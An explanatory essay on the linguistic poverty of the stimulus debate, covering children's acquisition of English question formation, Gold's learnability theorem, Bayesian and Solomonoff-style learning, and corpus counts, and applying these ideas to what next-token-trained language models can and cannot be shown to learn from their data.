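# Lessons from the poverty of the stimulus debate for predicting what next-token training learns

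## What does the poverty of the stimulus argument say?

According to the poverty of the stimulus argument, children learn grammatical rules that the speech around them does not single out from other possible rules, so something in the child must favour those rules. The linguist Noam Chomsky developed the argument from the 1960s onwards and named it in 1980. Chomsky and other nativists, who think that much of grammar is inborn, conclude that every child starts with some knowledge of what human grammars can be like, which they call universal grammar. Empiricists reply that ordinary speech contains enough information for a child with good general learning abilities to learn the rules.

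The dispute now also concerns language models, the programs behind today's chat assistants. A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text. However long the text is, more than one account of what produced it will fit, and those accounts can disagree about situations the text doesn't cover. Anyone trying to predict what grammar, picture of the world or goals a model will acquire therefore faces the same problem as the linguists, though what they know and don't know is different.

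### One question, two rules

The standard example is the English yes/no question. Speakers turn "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?" by moving the auxiliary "is" to the front. A child who hears many such pairs could equally well infer the rule "move the first auxiliary" or the rule "move the auxiliary of the main clause". The first rule is linear because it refers only to the order of the words. The second is hierarchical, or "structure-dependent", because the child has to know how the words group into phrases and clauses to apply it.

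The linear and hierarchical rules give the same result on simple sentences, which have only one auxiliary to move. They give different results on "The man who is tall is happy". The subject of this sentence contains a relative clause, "who is tall", which describes the man and has its own "is". The linear rule moves the first "is", the one in the relative clause, and produces "Is the man who tall is happy?", which is ungrammatical. The hierarchical rule moves the "is" of the main clause and produces "Is the man who is tall happy?"

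The example is a problem for a simple theory of learning because the wrong rule looks easier. In *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, Crain and Nakayama (1987) adopt Chomsky's point that finding the first "is" in a string of words takes less computation than finding the main clause. A child who tried the simplest rule first should therefore start with the linear one. The child also can't rely on hearing where clauses begin and end, because speakers give some cues in their intonation but listeners often fail to use them.

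### The premises and two conclusions

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Many rules fit. The sentences a child hears are compatible with several rules, which disagree about sentences the child has not heard.
2. The evidence does not decide. The child meets too few of the sentences on which the rules disagree, and adults do not reliably correct mistakes.
3. Children converge. They nevertheless end up with the same rule as the adults around them.
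4. So the learner has a bias. Something in the child favours that rule over its rivals.

Chomsky developed the argument in parts over about fifteen years. In 1965 he argued that people acquire their grammar from limited and fragmentary speech. In 1971 he described the restriction to hierarchical rules as an "innate schematism applied by the mind to the data of experience". By 1980 he was claiming that a person "might go through much or all of his life" without meeting the evidence that settles the rule for forming questions. Ambridge et al. (2014), who reject universal grammar, say this last claim is probably an exaggeration, because researchers have found in recorded speech to children a few questions that provide this evidence. But they accept that such questions are too rare to teach the rule directly.

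Step 4 is a weak conclusion that hardly anyone disputes. It requires only an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. Every learner that goes beyond its data has one. "Choose the shortest rule" and "expect the future to resemble the past" are both biases. King (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, quotes Chomsky in 1975 on the existence of innate structure: "No rational person denies this". Chomsky's opponent, the philosopher W. V. Quine, sided with the behaviourists (psychologists who explained speech as a product of conditioning), but King quotes him as writing that the behaviourist was "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate apparatus".

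The strong conclusion is that children have an innate bias specific to language, which restricts grammars as such. This conclusion needs a further premise, that no general bias would have picked out the same rule, and that premise is the weakest part of the argument. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) assembles a version of the argument from earlier statements. In this version, a learner looks for the right rule $h_0$ in a set of candidates $H = \{h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_n\}$. The input cannot eliminate most of the candidates, yet learners reliably reach $h_0$. It is "not obvious" how a purely general learning procedure could do that, and so learners must have linguistic biases. A single general learner that reached $h_0$ from comparable input would remove this support for linguistic biases, which is why linguists on both sides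 care about what language models can do.

Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz, two critics of the argument, gave another reconstruction in 2002, which King restates. In their version, people learn their language either from data or through innate priming. Someone who learns from data can't acquire anything for which the crucial evidence is missing. Infants do acquire such things, so they learn through innate priming. This version leaves out learners who have general biases and also learn from data. The argument also depends on what counts as crucial evidence.

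### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers on language acquisition sort evidence along two lines. Positive evidence shows that a form is allowed, and negative evidence shows that a form is not allowed. Direct evidence consists of cases of the disputed construction itself, while indirect evidence comes from elsewhere and needs an inference. For the question rule the four combinations look like this:

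| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | The child hears "Is the man who is tall happy?" | The child says "Is the man who tall is happy?" and an adult corrects it |
| **Indirect** | The child hears "The boy who is tall is smiling" and then "Yes, he is happy", where "he" stands in for the whole phrase "the boy who is tall" | In years of listening the child never hears anyone say "Is the man who tall is happy?" |

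The nativist argument, as Yang and colleagues describe it, works by eliminating kinds of evidence that children might learn from. Parents do not give the relevant explicit corrections. Direct positive evidence is scarce or missing, and for questions like the one about the tall man, the usual estimate is under one sentence in a thousand. Children therefore have to rely mainly on indirect positive evidence, which fits more than one rule.

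Crain and Nakayama add that even direct positive evidence might not correct a child who had started with the linear rule. On hearing "Is the man who is tall happy?", the child could add the hierarchical rule as a second way of asking questions and keep the linear one. The mistake would then persist until someone objected, and children seem to ignore such objections. Children make other overgeneralisations for years, producing sentences such as "Who deaded my kitty cat?" from about the age of three until at least seven. The problem doesn't arise if children never adopt the linear rule. It could also be solved if they kept only one rule for each job unless the speech around them clearly supported two, because they would then drop the linear rule once they had the hierarchical one. But that preference is also an inductive bias, and Crain and Nakayama see no straightforward way to apply it to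 rules of syntax.

Empiricists emphasize indirect positive evidence. Ambridge et al. point to the exchange in the table about the smiling boy. Pronouns presumably refer back to noun phrases in this way thousands of times a day, and each case is evidence that "John", "the tall boy" and "the boy who is tall" can fill the same place in a sentence. A child who has noticed this already treats "the boy who is tall" as a unit. Ambridge et al. concede that the child may need some general biases to notice it, such as a tendency to connect strings of words with things in the world, but they regard these as different in kind from an innate principle of grammar. So the dispute over the strong conclusion is partly about how much indirect evidence there is and partly about what sort of learner could use it.

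### What children do

To test whether children converge on the hierarchical rule, Crain and Nakayama studied thirty children aged between three years two months and five years eleven months. One experimenter operated a doll of Jabba the Hutt, the *Star Wars* character, while the other showed the child a picture and gave an instruction such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". The instruction has both auxiliaries in the order of a statement, so the child had to work out the word order of the question. The child first had to form three simple questions, to check that they could form questions at all, and then six with a relative clause in the subject. The linear rule gives an ungrammatical result for all six.

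The children found the task hard. Of 168 questions, 67 were ungrammatical. The younger half of the group got 62 per cent wrong and the older half 20 per cent. The kind of mistake is what matters, though:

| Type of error | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the auxiliary | "Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?" | 39 |
| Restarting the question | "Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?" | 15 |
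| Other | | 13 |
| Moving the first auxiliary | "Is the boy that watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" | 0 |

No child made the error that the linear rule predicts. Crain and Nakayama attributed the other errors to the strain of producing long sentences, and accuracy did vary widely between sentences. Children were right 81 per cent of the time on "The boy who is unhappy is watching Mickey Mouse" and 42 per cent of the time on "The boy who was holding the plate is crying".

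The doubling errors are harder to dismiss. Five of the six test sentences contained "is" twice, so we can't tell which "is" the child copied to the front. If it was the one in the relative clause, the child did what the linear rule predicts. Crain and Nakayama ran a second experiment on this point and still concluded in favour of the hierarchical rule. But children of three or four have been listening to speech for years, so even if they made no errors of this kind, they could have learned the hierarchical rule from what they heard.

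Two decades later Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, reported two similar experiments in which children did occasionally move the wrong auxiliary. The pattern of doubling errors also suggested that children were sensitive to which words tend to occur next to each other in speech. Ambridge and colleagues concluded that the data did not support an innate constraint. Their results refute the claim that children never make the error, which had given the argument much of its rhetorical force. But the results are consistent with convergence, since an occasional slip is not evidence that a child holds the linear rule, and everyone ends up with the hierarchical one, if slowly. Children of six to seven in the 2008 experiments were right only about 65 per cent of the time.

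Even if the children had made no errors, the results would not have shown which bias was responsible. Steven Pinker suggested to Crain and Nakayama that children might avoid moving words out of clauses that carry background information. Relative clauses usually carry such information, so this conversational principle yields the same questions as the hierarchical rule, and Crain and Nakayama acknowledged that their data could not exclude it. Ambridge et al. develop the idea by noting that if someone says "The boy who is smoking is crazy", a listener can answer "No, sane" but not "No, drinking beer", because only the main clause is an assertion.

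Crain and Nakayama tested one rival explanation, that children build the rule from meaning. Children did as well on "Is it raining?" as on "Is rain falling in this picture?", although "it" refers to nothing, and Crain and Nakayama concluded that the children's rule was purely syntactic. Ambridge et al. object that only three items in the experiment had a subject that refers to nothing, and that all three were close to stock phrases a child could have learned whole.

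Another proposal is that children combine two patterns they do hear, the simple question "Is [thing] [action]ing?" and the description "the [thing] who's [property]". Since the description names a thing, it can fill the [thing] slot in the question. Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery (2020), in *Teaching the unlearnable*, trained 122 children aged four to six over five sessions. All of them practised simple questions. Half also practised phrases like "the bird who's sad", and the other half "the sad bird". Overall, the groups did equally well on complex questions afterwards. The children who had practised the longer phrases doubled the auxiliary less often and did better on the first test question, but many of the children had evidently mastered complex questions beforehand, so the training could add little. The proposal remains possible and largely untested. A simulated network built by Fitz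 and Chang (2017) learned complex questions without examples of them when it started from a structured representation of the message, which hints that the bias need not lie in syntax.

### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. In next-token prediction, training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, and then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the actual token becomes slightly more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ it is

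$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that gave each a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is $e^L$ and is also better when lower. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

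Two models can have the same perplexity on ordinary text but have learned different rules, because the rules may differ only on sentences that ordinary text almost never contains. Researchers therefore test models on minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and the other not. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's successive tokens. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. "Is the man who is tall happy?" and "Is the man who tall is happy?" are a convenient pair because they contain the same words and differ only in the position of one "is".

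Any comparison between a language model and a child should account for how much text the model was trained on. Estimates of how many words a child hears by age five range from about 6 million to 60 million. In studies of language models, "child-scale data" usually means 10 to 100 million words. Large commercial models are trained on many thousands of times more.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document in almost any voice. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on examples of good answers, and they also train it with rewards. A person, another model or an automatic check scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

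The four kinds of evidence apply fairly well to language models. Pretraining text is almost all positive evidence, apart from the occasional grammar book or online correction. It also provides indirect negative evidence, because giving probability to tokens that do not appear leaves less for those that do, which raises the loss. A low score in post-training is direct negative evidence, which children get very little of for their grammar.

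### Data, bias and the learned rule

What a learner ends up with depends on its data and its bias together. Bayes' rule from probability theory gives a compact way to write this. For two rules $h_1$ and $h_2$ and data $D$,

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

The left side is how strongly the learner favours $h_1$ after seeing the data. The first factor on the right compares how well the two rules predict the data, and the last is the bias, the learner's preference before seeing the data. If $D$ contains only simple questions and both rules predict them equally well, the first factor is 1, and it stays at 1 however many more simple questions the learner sees. The data then underdetermine the rule, and the learner's preference depends only on its bias. Indirect evidence matters because it can move the first factor away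 from 1 even when $D$ contains none of the disputed sentences. Separating the evidence from the bias is useful even if neither children nor networks carry out this calculation.

The linguist knows the outcome, adult grammar, has a fair idea of the data, and infers the bias from them. Someone forecasting what a language model will learn wants to predict the outcome from the data, which they know at least in principle, and the bias, of which they know only part. Developers can read the code for the network and its training procedure, but researchers mostly have to find out by experiment which rules these favour. Linguists and forecasters therefore risk different errors. A linguist who overlooks some indirect evidence will conclude that the child has a bias that the data made unnecessary. If a forecaster assumes that the model shares human biases, they will predict the rule that a person would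 have learned from the same text.

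## Can a rule be identified from correct examples alone?

The argument about English questions depends on how often children hear particular sentences. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold asked more generally whether a learner that hears only correct sentences, with no limit on how many, can work out which language they come from. He proved that for many collections of languages it can't, and many cognitive scientists took the proof as support for innate grammar. But Gold used a very demanding definition of learning, and researchers who took probability into account got more positive results.

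### Gold's theorem

Gold treated a language as a set of sentences and defined learning as follows:

- A text for a language is an endless sequence of its sentences in which each one appears at least once. The order is free, repeats are allowed, and there are no incorrect sentences.
- A learner is any function that takes the sentences so far and returns a guess at the language.
- A learner identifies a language in the limit if, on every text for that language, its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again. The learner need not know when this has happened.
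- A learner identifies a class of languages if it identifies every language in the class.

Gold's theorem is that no learner can identify, from texts, a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. (Gold's original version has an exception for texts produced by a restricted kind of program, but this exception has no obvious psychological meaning.) Johnson points out in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (2004) that the proof needs only an endless chain of ever larger languages and their union, rather than all the finite languages.

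Here is such a chain. $L_1$ contains only "It is old". $L_2$ adds "It is very old", $L_3$ adds "It is very very old", and so on. $L_\infty$ allows any number of "very"s. For any learner, a speaker can construct a text that defeats it:

1. The speaker repeats "It is old" until the learner guesses $L_1$. If it never does, the speaker carries on forever, and the learner has failed on a text for $L_1$.
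2. Once the learner guesses $L_1$, the speaker adds "It is very old" and alternates the two sentences until the learner guesses $L_2$. Everything so far belongs to $L_2$, so this is a legitimate text. A learner that never guesses $L_2$ has failed on $L_2$.
3. The speaker continues in the same way through $L_3$, $L_4$ and the rest.
4. If the learner never gets stuck, the text ends up containing every sentence of $L_\infty$, so it is a text for $L_\infty$. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely often and has therefore failed on $L_\infty$.

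Guessing $L_\infty$ early doesn't help. If the learner guesses it while the speaker is still using $L_3$, the speaker can stay with $L_3$ forever, and no sentence of $L_3$ contradicts $L_\infty$. Correct examples can show that a guess is too small, but not that it is too large.

In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that a class of languages is learnable exactly when each language in it has a finite set of sentences that is not wholly contained in any smaller language in the class that lies within it. $L_\infty$ has no such set, because any finite set of its sentences has a longest member and so fits inside some $L_n$. If we remove $L_\infty$ from the class, learning becomes easy, because the learner can always guess the smallest language that contains everything it has heard. The complexity of the sentences doesn't affect learnability, though Johnson lists several authors who thought it did. With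 negative evidence, such as a speaker labeling "It is very very very old" as incorrect, the learner can rule out $L_\infty$ at once, and labels of this kind let Gold's learners identify far larger classes.

### Three demands and a missing deadline

Gold's theorem covers all learners, including those that prefer simple grammars or treat the absence of an expected sentence as evidence against it. Some empiricists have replied to Gold that children can use this indirect negative evidence. Johnson rejects this reply because the speaker can design the text so that this strategy fails too. Within Gold's framework, the only remedy is to shrink the class of languages the learner must handle. This attracted nativists, who reasoned that because children do learn, they must start with restrictions on which languages they consider.

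The framework itself is the weak point, partly because it requires the learner to succeed whatever order the sentences come in. The speaker in the proof withholds each new sentence until the learner has committed to a guess, which parents don't do. Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, give the example of a text in which "goed" is a correct past tense of "go" but first appears after a billion uses of "went".

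Gold also requires the learner to get the language exactly right. Chater and Vitányi note that two native speakers who differ on a single rule disagree about infinitely many sentences. Neither has learned the other's language by Gold's standard, although they understand each other.

The third demand is that one learner must succeed on every language in the class. The theorem shows that each learner fails on some language, but that language need not be English or resemble any human language. An empiricist can credit children with general learning abilities without claiming that they could learn every conceivable language.

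Gold's model is too lenient in one respect, because it gives the learner unlimited time. Johnson cites an estimate that a child acquires a language after about 4,280,000 sentences. Under any fixed deadline, even a class of two languages can become unlearnable, because the speaker can stick to sentences that both languages share until the deadline passes. So being identifiable by Gold's learners and being acquirable by children are different properties, and neither implies the other. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which causes no trouble for actual calculators. Gold's limit similarly applies only to bizarre texts, so it tells us very little about children.

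### What probability adds

In 1969 the computer scientist James Horning studied learning from sentences drawn independently at random from a grammar that gives every sentence a fixed probability. He showed that, for grammars built from phrase rules such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", a learner using Bayes' rule converges, with probability 1, on a grammar that gives the right probabilities. Gold's misleading texts, which depend on the order of the examples, are still possible, but their total probability is zero. If a speaker would normally use a sentence 1 per cent of the time, the chance that it fails to appear in 1,000 random draws is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, and this chance keeps shrinking with more draws.

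A learner who knows that the examples are random can treat absence as evidence. Suppose rule A allows 10 types of sentence, and rule B allows those 10 and 10 more. If speakers choose at random among the types their rule allows, each type has a probability of 1/10 under A and 1/20 under B. Every example that fits A is therefore twice as probable under A as under B, and after $n$ of them

$$\frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} = \frac{(1/10)^n}{(1/20)^n} = 2^n$$

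Ten examples favour A by $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. Psychologists call this the size principle: of two rules that fit, the one that allows less gains with every example. It can also overcome a strong initial preference. The table shows what happens to a learner who starts out thinking B is 100 times as likely as A:

| Examples, all fitting A | Factor in favour of A | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 to 1 for B |
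| 6 | 64 | 1.6 to 1 for B |
| 7 | 128 | 1.3 to 1 for A |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 to 1 for A |
| 14 | 16,384 | 164 to 1 for A |

If B is the right rule, the learner will usually find out quickly, because the first sentence that only B allows eliminates A.

So few examples are enough only because half of what B allows is missing. If the extra sentences would make up a share $\varepsilon$ of speech under B, each example favours A by a factor of $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. Overturning the same 100 to 1 preference then takes 459 examples if the share is 1 per cent, about 4,600 if it is one in a thousand, and 4.6 million if it is one in a million. A child soon hears 4,600 sentences, but 4.6 million is slightly more than the estimate of all the sentences a child needs.

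Crain and Nakayama worried that a child who learned the right rule for questions might keep the linear one as a second option. The size principle offers an answer, because a child with both rules should expect to hear both word orders. If the child expects them equally often, each correct question with a relative clause in its subject doubles the odds against keeping both rules, and seven such questions would overturn odds of 100 to 1 in favor of keeping both. The child needs no correction or special principle of grammar, but does need to hear a few of these rare questions.

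The principle doesn't help when two rules make the same predictions about everything the learner hears. A learner who starts with odds of 100 to 1 for the linear rule over the hierarchical one will therefore keep those odds, however many simple questions it hears. The absence of complex questions doesn't change the odds either, because under both rules the learner would expect to hear such questions equally often, only with the words in a different order.

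### Comparing whole grammars

Children don't learn the rule for questions in isolation, however. They need a grammar for everything they hear, and one that describes statements well may also determine how questions are formed. In *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) tested this idea on transcripts of speech to a child known as Adam. They replaced each word with its category, such as noun or auxiliary, which left more than 21,000 sentences of about 2,300 types. They then compared several kinds of grammar. One listed the sentence types. Others were regular grammars, which build a sentence from left to right without grouping words into nested phrases. The hierarchical ones were context-free grammars, which do have nested phrases.

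Each grammar's score combined a prior that favoured short grammars with a likelihood that favoured a tight fit to the sentences. A list of the sentences fits perfectly but is very long, while a grammar that allows any string of words is very short but assigns almost all its probability to sentences nobody says. When Perfors and colleagues used only the most frequent sentence types, the simpler kinds of grammar scored best. On the full set, a context-free grammar scored best because it could reuse one description of a noun phrase wherever noun phrases occur. That grammar also allowed questions like the one about the tall man and excluded the ungrammatical version. The transcripts contained neither, so the evidence for this distinction came indirectly, from the rest of the language.

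The learner in this study could already represent a hierarchical grammar, and the researchers supplied the main candidates. So the result shows that a learner with a general preference for short descriptions that fit the data closely can choose phrase structure based on a child's input, but not how a child would come up with the candidates.

Robert Berwick, Paul Pietroski, Beracah Yankama and Noam Chomsky replied in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (2011) that the study doesn't address what nativists want to explain, which is the fact that the rules relating one sentence to another depend on structure. A language could have nested phrases and still form questions by moving the first auxiliary. They also stress meaning. English speakers can use "Can eagles that fly eat?" to ask whether eagles that fly are able to eat, but not to ask whether eagles that are able to fly eat. A grammar that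 only accepts the right string of words doesn't explain why "can" goes with "eat".

The objection limits what the study shows but doesn't overturn it. Perfors and colleagues did not model the link between a statement and its question, so they did not show that a child could learn it. They did weaken the inference that the evidence doesn't decide between the rules because it contains almost no direct examples. Once a learner has good reason to treat "the man who is tall" as a unit, a question rule stated over such units adds little to the grammar, while a rule that operates on words inside them adds more. The strength of this effect depends on the notation the learner uses for its grammars, which is itself a bias.

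### A bound on errors of prediction

Chater and Vitányi dropped Horning's restriction to particular kinds of grammar and his assumption that sentences are drawn independently, which is false of real speech. They assumed only that some computable process, with access to coin flips, produces the text. Their learner is an idealisation that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It predicts the next symbol by combining the predictions of every program that could have produced the text so far, giving a program of length $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$.

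Suppose the text is in binary code. Let $\mu$ stand for the true probabilities and $\lambda$ for the learner's. At position $j$ the two may give different probabilities that the next symbol is 0. Let $s_j$ be the square of that difference, averaged over the texts that could have come before, with each text weighted by its true probability. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} s_j \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) \;\approx\; 0.35\,K(\mu)$$

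where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\mu$.

The proof starts from the fact that this shortest program is one of the learner's own candidates, with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The learner therefore gives any text at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times its true probability:

$$\lambda(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$$

Taking logarithms shows that the learner's expected shortfall over a whole text is at most $K(\mu)$ bits, however long the text is. This shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls at each position, and the squared error at each position is at most $(\ln 2)/2$ times the shortfall there.

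Suppose the shortest program for English conversation, including everything that influences what people say, is a million bits long. The true length is unknown and could be much larger. The total expected squared error over an infinite text is then at most about 347,000. Over the first billion binary symbols, the average is at most 0.00035 per symbol, or a typical error of under two percentage points.

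Because the total is finite, the learner can't keep making the same mistake at a steady rate forever. Chater and Vitányi apply this to a subtle contrast in English. "John is too stubborn to expect anyone to talk to" is grammatical, but "John is too stubborn to visit anyone who talked to" is not. If a learner never mastered the difference, it would keep expecting the wrong continuations, and the errors would add up to infinity. They also prove that the total probability the learner gives to ungrammatical next words is finite, provided the text contains no mistakes. So there is no logical barrier to learning from positive evidence.

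They acknowledge that their result is about what information the text contains. No computer can run the ideal learner exactly, and the theorem does not guarantee that a child, or any real program, could come close with the speech available in childhood.

Weighting errors by true probability also makes the bound weak for rare constructions. Suppose the learner treats the two word orders as equally likely in questions like the one about the tall man, although speakers only ever use one. If we count one wrong prediction per question, the squared error is 0.25 each time. With a million-bit program, the bound allows about 1.4 million such errors. If one sentence in a thousand is such a question, the learner could keep making the error for 1.4 billion sentences without violating the bound, which is more than 300 times what a child is thought to need. If the questions never occur, the bound places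 no limit on how long the learner could treat the two orders as equally likely.

The ideal learner would probably settle the matter long before reaching this bound, but how soon depends on its bias. Program lengths differ from one programming language to another, and Chater and Vitányi estimate that simple grammatical formalisms differ by hundreds or perhaps thousands of bits, which they consider fairly small. Yet a preference of 1,000 bits means prior odds of $2^{1000}$ to 1, and cancelling it takes 1,000 examples that each favor the alternative two to one. A child meets a thousand examples of a common construction very quickly but may never meet that many of a rare one.

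### Equal loss, different rules

A learner can therefore predict almost perfectly without having the right rule. For language models the problem takes a precise form. The lowest loss any model can reach on a kind of text depends on how unpredictable the text is. The amount by which a model $q$ exceeds this minimum, added up over a whole text, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution $p$:

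$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The sum weights each text $x$ by its true probability, so what the model does after a prompt that never occurs under $p$ has no effect on it. Two models can both have zero divergence and still continue that prompt in completely different ways. Statisticians call such behaviour non-identifiable, meaning that even infinite data would not determine it.

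Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Position* with a very small language. Each of its sentences is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, such as "aabb". Two rules together define the language: there are as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on all such sequences up to 256 symbols long. They then gave the networks eight-symbol prompts that could not begin any sentence of the language, mostly because they already broke the second rule. A shorter example is "abaa". A network can still obey the first rule by continuing with "bb", which makes three of each letter, but doing so would not lower its training loss.

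For comparison, they trained two more sets of networks on data that also included examples of how to continue impossible prompts. In one set, the continuations kept the numbers of a's and b's equal, and in the other, the continuations made them unequal.

| Training | Loss on ordinary sequences | Continuations with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 44% (range 34–63%) |
| Extra examples with equal numbers | 0.0199 | 83% (range 63–100%) |
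| Extra examples with unequal numbers | 0.0223 | 0% |

The losses are too similar to show which network kept the rule. The extreme results come from the extra examples, so they don't show that ordinary training would produce such networks. The ordinary networks are better evidence about bias. Untrained networks scored zero, so something in the architecture and the training procedure led the ordinary ones to keep the first rule fairly often after the second had failed. Their results also varied considerably, although the networks differed only in their random starting points and other chance features of training. Theory offers little help in predicting such behaviour because, as *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) notes, most of it assumes that test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

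Real language models give every possible text some probability, and human writers might too. If every text can occur, infinite data would in principle determine the trained model's behaviour everywhere, but this makes little difference in practice. Suppose a model is perfect except after a kind of prompt that begins one text in a billion, where it gives the right next token a probability of 1 per cent instead of 99 per cent. Its loss on that token is higher by $\ln 99$, or about 4.6, but averaged over all texts the increase is 0.0000000046, which is too small to notice on a loss curve.

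Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They take an idealised source of text for which perfect prediction is known to produce this ability. They then construct a model that matches the perfect predictor except after prompts with many worked examples, where it swaps the two most likely answers. Such prompts become exponentially rarer as the number of examples grows, so the model's divergence can be made arbitrarily small even though it has lost the ability.

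Two models can even make the same predictions on every input and still respond differently to further training. Reizinger and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Liu and colleagues embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing its predictions. Training the larger network in the usual way produced a different solution with the same pretraining loss. After fine-tuning on a new task, the two solutions differed in accuracy by 10 per cent.

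## How much evidence do children get, and what can statistics extract from it?

A learner that follows Bayes' rule needs only a handful of questions like "Is the man who is tall happy?" to give up the linear rule. Linguists could check whether children hear that many by counting, but for decades most relied on their impressions. When they did count, they found some relevant questions but disagreed about whether there were enough. Meanwhile, psychologists found that infants pick up statistical patterns in speech within minutes, which raised the possibility that children don't need these rare questions.

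### Counting the missing questions

In *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* (2002), Pullum and Scholz accepted that children learn the question rule and need certain sentences to do so. They challenged only the claim that children don't hear those sentences.

Pullum and Scholz began with the *Wall Street Journal* of 1987 to 1989, which contains about 23,000 questions. The fifteenth distinguished the two rules: "How fundamental are the changes these events portend?" So did the 180th, a yes/no question of the kind Chomsky had discussed, "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?" About 1 per cent of the first 500 questions did. Children don't read the *Wall Street Journal*, so Pullum and Scholz also looked at recordings of adults talking to a girl called Nina. In one session, when she was just over two, they found three such questions, including "Where's the other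 dolly that was in here?" The linear rule would have moved "was" instead of "is" and produced "Where was the other dolly that in here is?"

Pullum and Scholz estimated how many such questions a child hears using a study by Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who had followed 42 American children from age one to three. Hart and Risley estimated that by three a child in a professional family has heard 30 million words, a child in a working-class family 20 million and a child in a family on welfare 10 million. At four words per utterance, the lowest figure gives 2.5 million utterances. About 30 per cent of what parents said to their children was questions, which gives 750,000 questions. If 1 per cent of those are relevant, the child hears 7,500. Pullum and Scholz wrote that even if this estimate was ten times too high, the child would still hear 750 relevant questions before turning three.

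In another of their cases, children may not need to hear the rare sentences. In 1973 the linguist John Kimball argued that children must work out for themselves that "It may have been raining" is grammatical, because sentences with three auxiliaries in a row are "vanishingly rare". Pullum and Scholz found such sentences in almost every novel they searched, and in *Peter Pan* and *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. They estimated that one turns up every 3,000 to 4,000 sentences. But a child who has learned from shorter sentences that "may" can be followed by "have", "have" by "been", and "been" by "raining" can combine them without having heard the full sequence.

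### Is it enough?

Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied that finding some evidence does not show that there is enough of it. Since nobody knows how many examples a child needs, they proposed comparing how often children hear the evidence for different things they learn. If children learn two things at about the same age, and each involves a choice between two options, the evidence for each should be about equally frequent.

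Legate and Yang's main comparison was with how children learn that English requires subjects. Young English-speaking children often leave out the subject of a sentence and stop doing so at around three. Legate and Yang took the deciding evidence to be sentences such as "There is a man here", where "there" refers to nothing and is present only because English requires a subject. Such sentences made up 140 of a sample of 11,214 adult sentences, or 1.2 per cent. Legate and Yang found the same percentage for the evidence for a German and Dutch word-order rule that children also master at about three. French children learn where to put the verb relative to words like "not" by about eighteen months, and the evidence for that makes up 7 per cent of sentences.

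Legate and Yang then counted relevant questions in all 56 of Nina's files and in the recordings of Adam, the child whose transcripts Perfors and colleagues later used. Pullum and Scholz happened to have reported on the file with the most examples.

| | Adult sentences | Relevant yes/no questions | Relevant "wh" questions (where, what) | Share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 46,499 | 0 | 14 | 0.03% |
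| Adam | 20,372 | 0 | 4 | 0.02% |

The share for Nina is 40 times lower than 1.2 per cent. (Legate and Yang also give 0.068 per cent, which is a share of her questions rather than of all sentences.) The kind of question in Chomsky's original example never occurred in nearly 67,000 sentences. Legate and Yang concluded that children know without experience that rules depend on structure.

The new counts refute the estimate of 7,500. Pullum and Scholz had assumed that constructions are about as common in newspapers as in speech to children, and although they acknowledged that this might be wrong, it was off by a factor of about 15. Their fallback figure still holds, because at the rate found in Nina's recordings, a child who hears 2.5 million utterances by age three hears about 750 relevant questions. The two sides therefore roughly agree on the number and disagree on whether it is enough. A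 child who hears 750 of these questions also hears about 30,000 sentences with the empty "there", and Legate and Yang infer that a child needs close to that many examples to make a choice of this kind.

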